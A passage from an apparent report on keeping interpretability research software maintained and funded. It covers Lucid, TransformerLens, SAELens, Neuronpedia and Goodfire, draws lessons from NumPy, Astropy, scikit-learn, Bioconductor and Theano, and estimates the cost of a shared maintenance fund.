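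Google later removed that setting, according to a reply in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The only date for the change comes from *MobileNet Colab Notebooks for TensorFlow 2*, where a user of another company's notebooks wrote that support had ended on 1 August 2022. If that date is right, Lucid's notebooks stopped working about six months before the last change to its repository. By then, much of the field had moved from image models to language models and from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

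Ecosyste.ms records 4,683 stars, 656 forks and 85 open issues for Lucid's archived repository. A researcher can still run Lucid on her own machine with TensorFlow 1.15, which needs Python 3.7 or older. Lucid's open licence also allowed unaffiliated developers to adapt the code for PyTorch, and their version, Lucent, keeps the method available. According to its package page, *torch-lucent*, one short command still draws an image of what a chosen part of a model responds to, although the developers describe Lucent as "pre-alpha".

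Meyer removed the SAE class from TransformerLens 2.0 without warning, but users had a replacement in SAELens. The class was only weeks old. If he had kept it in version 2.0, his new versioning rules would have required him to support it until version 3.0, almost two years later, even though SAELens had its own version. Removing it at once was therefore reasonable, although releasing it so soon before the move to SAELens was a mistake. Meyer also kept a branch with the last 1.x release, which probably includes the class.

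Neuronpedia's game had collected about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 checks of them before Lin dropped it in favour of a research platform, according to his updates on Manifund. Joseph Bloom's SAEs gave the new platform about 295,000 feature pages, and the infrastructure Lin had built for the game helped him develop the platform much faster. It isn't clear whether researchers can still download the players' explanations. Exporting them then would have been useful, because human explanations are much harder to replace than the automatic ones that now fill the site.

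Goodfire left users with the least when it withdrew its tool. The public demo, launched in September 2024, let people adjust the features of Llama 3 8B and see how its answers changed. According to a February 2026 note at the top of Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated the demo and API. The note gives no reason and mentions no export tool or replacement.

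The page still explains how the demo worked. Goodfire's SAE turned the model's activations x at layer 19 into features h, then rebuilt an approximation x̂:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. To steer the model, the software changed a feature in h, computed a new x̂, added back the error x − x̂ from the original reconstruction, and passed the result to the next layer. Any researcher can reproduce these steps but needs the same weights, W_enc and W_dec, to get the same features. Training a new SAE on the same public chat data would give different features with different numbers. In January 2025 Goodfire published SAEs for two newer Llama models, and anyone who downloaded them can still use them. Experiments that used features available only through the API are much harder to repeat.

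### What Neuronpedia's open-sourcing protects

If Neuronpedia closed, its users would be better off than Goodfire's. In March 2025 its public data covered 11 models and included more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Lin also published tools for exporting and importing this kind of data, so a laboratory can load it into its own copy of the site. A group can also replace the parts of Neuronpedia it doesn't want. For example, it could keep the web pages and write its own inference server that accepts the same requests.

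A copy also protects researchers if the maintainers change direction. If Lin's team stopped displaying SAEs to focus on newer methods, another group could keep the old pages running. Lin promised to document changes to the database more carefully for people running their own copies.

But the public data is in storage that Neuronpedia's operators control. If they lost that account before anyone else had copied the data, the open-source code would be much less useful. A complete copy of 4 terabytes would take about 11 hours to download at 100 megabytes a second, and storing it in the cloud would cost $92 a month at $23 per terabyte. The collection has probably grown a lot since March 2025, because Gemma Scope 2 alone added about as many features as the whole site had then. Anyone making a backup would need to check that the export includes the newer data.

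Open-sourcing the code doesn't keep the website running. Even if someone else paid to host a copy, links in published papers would still go to `neuronpedia.org`. The public demo environment, which lets developers try the code without setting up a database, also runs on the original team's servers.

The public code doesn't replace the operators' knowledge either. When Lin released it, he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations with researchers. He also hadn't yet added tests for all the services, though he may have since. A university could find out how much still depends on him by trying to set up a working copy from the public files without his help.

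### How Theano's users kept it alive

Theano is an older example of a tool that its institution stopped developing. Researchers in a University of Montreal laboratory began work on this Python library in 2007. It turned mathematical expressions into fast programs and calculated their derivatives automatically, which made it one of the first widely used tools for training neural networks. In September 2017 Yoshua Bengio, who led the laboratory, announced that major development would end after version 1.0. By then, large companies were supporting competing frameworks. Version 1.0 came out that November, and the laboratory promised another year of minimal maintenance.

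Most people who trained neural networks moved from Theano to TensorFlow or PyTorch. The developers of PyMC, a library for Bayesian statistics, had a harder problem because their software was built on Theano. They first tried to build a new version on TensorFlow, but abandoned it in 2020 and took over a fork of Theano, which became Aesara. In late 2022 they forked Aesara to create PyTensor, which they maintain themselves.

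The laboratory was right to stop, since its original users had better options. The code survived because its licence allowed forks and one group of users needed it enough to maintain one. That group also had experienced programmers, which many interpretability laboratories lack. Even so, settling on the fork took about three years, so maintainers who close a project today shouldn't count on users to rescue it quickly.

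### Whether research tools deserve long-term upkeep

Some people argue that tools for a fast-changing field should get little maintenance, because researchers will soon replace the methods those tools support. SAEs are a good test of this argument. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were making fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

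They had tried to use SAEs to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that weren't in the training data. They compared the SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on a model's activations. The probes were almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

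Other tests have been discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods, though it didn't rule out other uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. In the conference version, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

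Sam Marks, who helped create the SAE library dictionary_learning, disagreed with part of DeepMind's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at classification, so the test was a poor way to judge SAEs. He was more interested in cases where researchers know a model relies on something irrelevant, such as gender, but lack the labelled data to train it out. With an SAE, they can find the features involved and switch them off. Marks accepted that a simpler method had since worked well on his own example, which weakened the evidence but not, in his view, the general argument.

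Smith and colleagues didn't abandon SAEs, which they expected to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. SAEs had helped them notice formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. Since then, Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope 2, SAEs have become available for Alibaba's Qwen models, and circuit-tracer has continued to use the closely related transcoders. These examples show that SAE software still had uses in 2026, though the large number of trained SAEs doesn't prove that they help researchers learn much.

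The case for ending a tool also depends on how many people would have to switch to another one. Suppose upkeep takes five hours a month and switching takes each active user 20 hours. Thirty users would spend 600 hours switching, as much as ten years of upkeep, while three users would spend 60 hours, or one year of upkeep. Even a year or two of basic maintenance can save a lot of work, because many users will finish their projects in that time and never need to switch.

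The argument for short-lived tools is therefore strongest for code that serves a single method and has few users. It is much weaker for TransformerLens and nnsight, because researchers who train linear probes need access to activations as much as those who train SAEs. SAELens falls in between. If interest in SAEs declined, Chanin could stop adding new designs and training options but keep the code that loads existing SAEs, so that researchers could still check published results that used them.

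## Comparing the field with other scientific software

The main interpretability libraries are only a few years old, too young to show which kinds of support last. NumPy, Astropy, scikit-learn and Bioconductor are much older, and between them their developers have tried volunteer work, foundation grants, company memberships and long-term government funding. These four are a biased sample because they all survived. Theano had a strong laboratory behind it too, but the laboratory stopped developing it after ten years.

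| | NumPy | Astropy | scikit-learn | Bioconductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Volunteers, with some paid developers since the first grants | Volunteers and staff lent by institutions | Staff of the research institute Inria and the company Probabl, and volunteers | A core team of about six, and outside contributors |
| Who pays | Foundations | Institutions and a foundation | Inria, companies and the French government | Mainly the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
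| Who decides | Contributors by consensus, with a steering council for disputes | A committee elected by voting members | Core developers, by consensus or vote | Elected technical and community boards |
| What went wrong | Old code piled up during the unpaid years | Most astronomers used it, but almost nobody paid for it | The first version lay dormant for years | One large grant pays for most of the core team |

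### Volunteers first, grants later

NumPy lets Python programs store large blocks of numbers and calculate with them. Travis Oliphant started it in the mid-2000s, and it had no grant of its own for more than a decade. In 2017 the Moore Foundation gave the University of California, Berkeley, $645,020 over two years for work on NumPy, according to NumFOCUS, a US non-profit that acts as fiscal sponsor for many scientific software projects.

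A second foundation, Sloan, added $659,359. By then NumPy had a lot of technical debt, meaning old code that makes later changes slower and riskier. The Sloan Foundation (2017) described this debt as a barrier both to new contributors and to the library's development. Years without paid upkeep had probably made it harder to recruit the volunteers the project relied on.

The two grants began as a single proposal, which the foundations split in half. The project's leader at Berkeley explained on the NumPy mailing list that the grants then ended up on different schedules (Smith (2017), in *Another grant update, & numpy job ad is up!*). He also had to get a job advertisement through the university's administration, which took until December 2017. Together the grants came to about $652,000 a year, which would pay for about three engineers at the $200,000 each assumed earlier for NDIF.

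NumPy later received $140,000 from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. According to Quansight Labs, part of a software consulting company, the money would pay for a technical writer, a web designer and some of one NumPy developer's time. Volunteers seldom offer to do technical writing or web design, so these are a sensible use of a grant.

Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, had a similar start. *The Astropy Problem* (2016) reported that volunteers had written and run the project for five years while most astronomers used it, and that it remained "effectively unfunded". Contributors received little or no formal recognition. The paper expressed personal opinions, not the project's official position, but the project's own paper, *The Astropy Project* (2018), also reported that the software had no direct funding for development. It said that people worked on the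 software in their own time, as part of their research, or because an institution had assigned them to it. NumFOCUS covered the project's direct costs, and there was no long-term plan.

The Moore Foundation then gave Astropy $900,000, the largest grant NumFOCUS had administered. NumFOCUS listed three uses for the money: keeping core team members who might otherwise leave, helping users become contributors and then maintainers, and making the project's governance more formal. The overall aim was to stop Astropy's success from depending on a few people. *The Astropy Project* (2022) still described a mix of volunteer and institutional effort, with most maintainers in Europe or on the US East Coast because institutions there had supported the work.

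The 2022 paper also explains that Astropy is in an awkward position because it is more specialised than NumPy but more general than packages for a single subfield, such as the study of planets around other stars. TransformerLens is in a similar position, between PyTorch and a specialised library such as SAELens. Funders of general software may think it too narrow, and research funders may think it too far from any particular result.

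Interpretability projects can't safely follow NumPy in going ten years with little funding. NumPy could survive that because a huge number of programmers needed it and its mathematics doesn't go out of date. An interpretability library has far fewer users who could step in, and its methods may change within a year or two. If a maintainer spends one year getting a grant and another hiring an engineer, the engineer may arrive to maintain a method that researchers have stopped using. A slow grant is better suited to software for general access to activations than to any one sparse autoencoder design.

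### An institute, a consortium and a company

scikit-learn provides standard machine-learning methods, such as ways of sorting data into categories. David Cournapeau began it in 2007 as a project for Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software for a few months. It then went dormant. A group of four relaunched it with the backing of Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and made the first public release in February 2010.

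*Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024), a case study of scikit-learn, attributes the project's survival partly to its mixture of funders. Inria has paid salaries, administered grants and provided offices since 2010. In 2018 the Inria Foundation set up a consortium that companies could join for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year, and their involvement in its committees depended on which level they chose. In November 2021 the French government announced €32 million to support scikit-learn as part of its AI strategy. That is by far the largest sum in this comparison, although an announcement doesn't show how much of the money reaches the people who review code.

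Inria has spun off a company, Probabl, which employs some of scikit-learn's core developers. The company can offer permanent jobs that don't end with a grant, but it has to earn money. If it failed, several experienced developers could leave scikit-learn at the same time, though others could continue developing the code under its open licence.

A small consortium might work for interpretability software. Four companies paying €50,000 each would provide €200,000 a year, roughly enough for two maintainers. Finding four would be difficult, because few companies study the inside of language models and some of them have their own tools, whereas any business with a table of data can use scikit-learn. A company that paid half the budget could also expect a strong say over which models the library supported first. The project could reduce that risk by selling members advice and early notice of changes,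 and leaving decisions about the code to the maintainers.

### Twenty years of public grants

Bioconductor is a collection of packages written in the programming language R for analysing biological data. Robert Gentleman and others started it in 2001. By October 2025 it had 2,361 software packages, according to *Bioconductor Notes, December 2025* (2025). Outside researchers write many of them, and volunteers review new ones before Bioconductor accepts them.

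Bioconductor's paid core team tests all the packages every night on Windows, macOS and Linux and publishes the whole collection twice a year. *Bioconductor 2024 Annual Report* (Kern, Doyle and Carey, 2025) lists six people on this team and puts the main grant at $1.3 million a year, which is less than $600 a year for each package. Three other people left during the year, and the report describes the team as "in chronic need of additional members".

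Bioconductor's main grant began in September 2006, according to *Bioconductor* (2021) in NIH RePORTER, a public database of US medical research grants. It was renewed several times and ran until 28 February 2026, and few software projects have had public money for so long. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, announced that a second team, led from New York and Colorado, had received a $5.2 million NIH grant for cancer genomics software. That grant lasts until June 2029, according to NIH RePORTER's *Cancer Genomics* (2024).

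Even so, NIH's genome institute cut the last year of Bioconductor's main grant in 2025 and then restored part of the money, according to the project's *Bioc Technical Advisory Board Minutes* (2025) for May. The board listed what a severe cut would endanger, including package reviews, distribution, updates to core software and the coordinated releases, but nobody had ever worked out what each of these cost. In October the project applied for another five years of funding. Although Bioconductor exists largely to maintain software, there was no explicit allocation of time or money for maintaining the core packages, according to that month's minutes.

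That autumn one of Bioconductor's five core engineers suddenly left the United States because of immigration concerns. This left seven public services without a viable maintainer, according to Mahmoud's funding request, *Maintaining and documenting seven Bioconductor services after sudden relocation of core engineer*. They included the login system and the page that shows whether other services are working. These services had a truck factor of 1 because they depended on a single engineer. The request was for $10,000 to pay the same engineer for 200 hours over a year to keep the services running and document how they worked. NumFOCUS funded it after a random draw.

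The US government shutdown also disrupted the Windows builds that autumn (Bioconductor, November 2025). When the main grant ended in February 2026, NIH hadn't decided whether to renew it. NIH let the project spend money left over from earlier years, which kept the team going "at reduced effort", according to Bioconductor's minutes for March. Bioconductor's minutes show that by 6 August the renewal had reached the stage at which NIH asks for final documents, which isn't yet an award. After almost twenty years of continuous support, the core team spent at least five months not knowing whether its main grant would continue, and NDIF could face the same gap in 2028.

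Bioconductor's elected boards give users and contributors a say, but elections haven't brought in many new people. In August 2025, the project noted that newcomers found it hard to join the technical board because voters usually re-elected existing members (Bioconductor, 2025). A year later, the board discussed letting members invite people with skills the project needed, but took no action.

Interpretability projects would benefit from Bioconductor's practice of testing packages together every night. A script could install the newest TransformerLens, SAELens and circuit-tracer on one machine each night and run all their tests. Chanin and Hanna would then learn within a day if a change in TransformerLens had broken their code. Bioconductor's schedule of two releases a year, however, would be too slow for tools that have to keep up with new models.

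The second is to ask researchers to plan for the work their projects create for maintainers. Bioconductor asks anyone writing a grant proposal to get in touch early if the project will need the core team's time or servers. Decode could ask the same of researchers who plan to train large sets of SAEs and publish them on Neuronpedia, so that their grants include some of the hosting costs.

Bioconductor also relies on donations for much of its computing. Microsoft provides the Windows machines and hosts large datasets, an engineer at Huawei runs another test machine, and an allocation from an NSF programme provides storage and GPUs. This spreads the cost, and losing one supplier wouldn't stop everything. Neuronpedia could look for similar donations, but its GPUs have to serve visitors all day, whereas a test machine can fail for a night without most users noticing.

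### Which funds were still making awards in 2026

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Essential Open Source Software for Science programme gave $58 million to more than 230 projects in six rounds, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). Its last call, *Essential Open Source Software for Science (Cycle 6)*, closed in October 2023, and Bioconductor (2026) recorded in May that the programme had ended.

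The same team now runs its successor, the Open Source for Science Fund, at Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that manages funds for several donors. The research organisation Biohub and the British foundation Wellcome provided the first $20 million, and an NIH office joined as a supporter in October (Open Source for Science Fund, 2026). The fund made its first awards on 30 November 2026. Its *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 18 projects that will share $10.1 million over two years, an average of about $280,000 a year each.

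The Open Source for Science Fund favours established software. A specialised tool can get up to $250,000 over two years and a widely used library up to $1 million. Research Software Kent's *Open Source for Science Fund* (2026), a notice from a British university group, adds that projects must be mature and that organisations anywhere in the world, including companies, can apply. But the first call was only for software that life scientists use. The maintainers of an interpretability library would have to show that biologists already relied on it, for example to study models trained on proteins, and few could do that now.

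Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses government money to support software that many other programs depend on. It invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies in its first two years, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*. Kindora's *Sovereign Tech Fund*, an undated entry in a directory of funders, lists the main conditions as an open licence, a cost above €50,000, and no other public money for the same work. The fund gives low priority to prototypes and end-user software, which would count against Neuronpedia. A shared library such as TransformerLens might have a better chance, although it is much further from basic infrastructure than a file-compression program.

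The Sovereign Tech Agency also has a fellowship that pays maintainers, community managers and technical writers. It was taking applications in March 2026, according to the agency's *Investing in the infrastructure of the 21st century*. This may be the easier route for a single maintainer, since it supports a person rather than a large project. But in 2025 the agency's *Applications Open* warned of delays of several months because parliament hadn't approved a budget.

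Other awards require applicants to have an eligible institution. Britain's Research Software Maintenance Fund pays specifically for upkeep, and its second round, announced in August 2026, funded 19 projects (Software Sustainability Institute's *Announcing the 19 projects funded through the Research Software Maintenance Fund*). First-round projects each needed a leader in the UK. In the United States, NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* had a deadline on 1 September 2026 and will have another each September.

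Universities can also employ research software engineers, whose main job is to write and maintain software for researchers rather than publish papers. Some work for one project, as NDIF's do, while others belong to a central group that serves many. A central group suits a small library because the library may need an engineer only one day a week, and the engineer keeps the job when a grant ends. CURIOSS, a network of university open-source offices, keeps a list called *Funding Opportunities*, which includes an NIH award of up to $300,000 over three years towards such salaries, with proposals due on 4 December 2026. The Sloan Foundation (2026) has given the University of Texas $2.1 million for a network of offices that support open-source work. Neither award is aimed at interpretability, but a professor whose laboratory uses SAELens could ask such an office for some of an engineer's time.

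### Whether money improves maintenance

The people who run these projects believe that funding helped, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the grants might suggest. After NumPy's first year with dedicated funding, its developers asked in a talk whether the grants had invigorated the project, "and how can we know?" (PyVideo, *Inside NumPy*).

The largest review is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, which covers 193 grants worth $51.8 million. All the funded proposals produced technical work, and grantees reported working with at least one other open-source project on nearly half of them. Grantees also said the money helped them recruit contributors. Maintainers of mature projects usually felt able to handle technical problems themselves, but wanted help with project management, building a community and planning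 for the future.

The review can't show how much of this the grants caused. The funder was assessing its own programme, and grantees reported many of the results to the organisation that paid them. The funder had also chosen projects that were already popular, so heavy use afterwards is weak evidence that the grants helped. Citations in papers measure how many people use a program, not how well it is maintained. The study of scikit-learn covers one project with several funders at once, so it can't separate the effect of the consortium's fees from that of Inria's salaries.

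None of these sources isolates the effect of funding on maintenance. A random draw like the one NumFOCUS used to award Bioconductor $10,000 could help measure it. Because chance decides who gets the money, researchers could compare the winners with the eligible projects that lost, looking a year later at how quickly each answered bug reports, how often it published fixes and how many people could make a release. The comparison would need many projects, since one busy maintainer could change the average. It would also measure only the effect of $10,000, which may be very different from that of a salary.

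### What a shared fund would cost

Suppose several donors set up one fund for interpretability software. It pays two full-time maintainers and keeps six months of their pay in reserve for gaps between grants. If s is one maintainer's yearly pay and f is again the fiscal sponsor's fee, the first year costs 3s ÷ (1 − f), which covers 2s in pay, s for the reserve, and the fee. Each later year costs 2s ÷ (1 − f).

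The table uses an 8% fee and three rates of pay from the field. The lowest is what Meyer asked for in 2025, and the middle is the rate of Bloom's 2023 research grant. The highest is for an engineer who could earn $120,000 in industry, with the costs of self-employment added.

| Yearly pay for each maintainer | Pay for two | Reserve | First year, with fee | Each later year, with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
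| $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $195,700 | $130,400 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $326,100 | $217,400 |
| $117,600 | $235,200 | $117,600 | $383,500 | $255,700 |

At the middle rate, three years would cost about $761,000. That is more than three times the known philanthropic grants for TransformerLens, Neuronpedia and SAELens over a similar period, but each later year would cost less than a tenth of NDIF's average annual award. The estimate doesn't include GPUs or servers, so Neuronpedia would need other money for those.

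In March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and four others gave $12.5 million to a joint fund for improving the security of open-source software, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which manages the money. A later year of the interpretability fund would cost less than 2% of that. The companies had an obvious reason to contribute because their own products depend on the software. They may be less willing to fund tools that mainly serve outside researchers.

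An endowment would remove the need to keep raising money, but it would require far more money at the start. The Open Source Endowment, a new non-profit, invests its donations and spends only the returns, which it expects to be about 5% a year. It had collected $693,000, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Учреждён фонд Open Source Endowment*. That would produce about $35,000 a year, enough for seven of its planned $5,000 grants. Paying two maintainers at the middle rate would require an endowment of about $4.3 million. Tying up that much money permanently makes little sense in a field whose tools may be obsolete in five years, so a spendable reserve is a better choice.

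To qualify for the fund, a project should have an open licence, a named maintainer, several research groups or other libraries that currently rely on it, and no salary that already covers its upkeep. The fund could also require a second person who can publish releases, and give projects six months to find one.

| Project | Would it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Yes | SAELens requires it, and no institution has a duty to maintain it |
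| SAELens | Yes | It has one active developer and many published SAEs that need it |
| circuit-tracer | Yes, for part of a salary | Its main developer also has a research career |
| nnterp | Yes, for a few hours a month | It is small but makes nnsight easier to use with different models |
| nnsight | Not yet | A federal award pays its engineers until April 2028 |
| Neuronpedia | For engineering only | Its servers could use up the whole budget |
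| pyvene, dictionary_learning and the older tools | Not without more evidence | Each would need to name a maintainer and show who uses it today |

One maintainer could then look after TransformerLens and the other SAELens, with some time left for circuit-tracer and nnterp. Each could approve the other's releases and cover when the other is ill. Larson and Chanin are the obvious candidates, if they wanted the jobs. The fund should check once a year whether researchers still use each library. If they have stopped using one, the fund could pay for a few months of work to shut it down in an orderly way, then give the remaining time to something else.

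### One organisation or several

The projects could go further than a shared fund and join a single organisation that owned the code and employed the maintainers. This has partly happened, as Decode now has SAELens and circuit-tracer as well as Neuronpedia. A larger organisation could apply for grants that are too big for a library with one developer. It could also employ a project manager, the kind of help the Chan Zuckerberg grantees wanted, and if a maintainer left, their colleagues would still know the code. Donors concerned with AI safety would have only one application to assess.

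The main danger is relying heavily on one grant. When Bioconductor's largest grant ran out, its whole core team had to reduce its work at the same time. Separate projects with separate donors are less likely to run short of money together, although interpretability projects already share several donors and, in some cases, a fiscal sponsor. When Bioconductor's technical board considered moving some of the project's work to Europe, it expected the split to make the project more resilient but to require more management.

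A single organisation might also be slow to drop old methods. Its staff would have a reason to defend the tools they know, and a committee with a member from each project might be reluctant to close any project. Separate teams can try different designs and check each other's results, as Lin's team did with interp-engine. A merged organisation could easily have rejected a second engine as a waste of money.

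For now, interpretability projects would probably do better to share funding, accounting and nightly tests, while each maintainer decides what goes into the code. NumFOCUS already works roughly like this for older software, handling the money for Astropy and Bioconductor, which have entirely separate developers and rules. Interpretability projects could try this with a two-year fund before anyone moved a repository, and any library could leave without recovering its name, website or publishing rights from a new owner.
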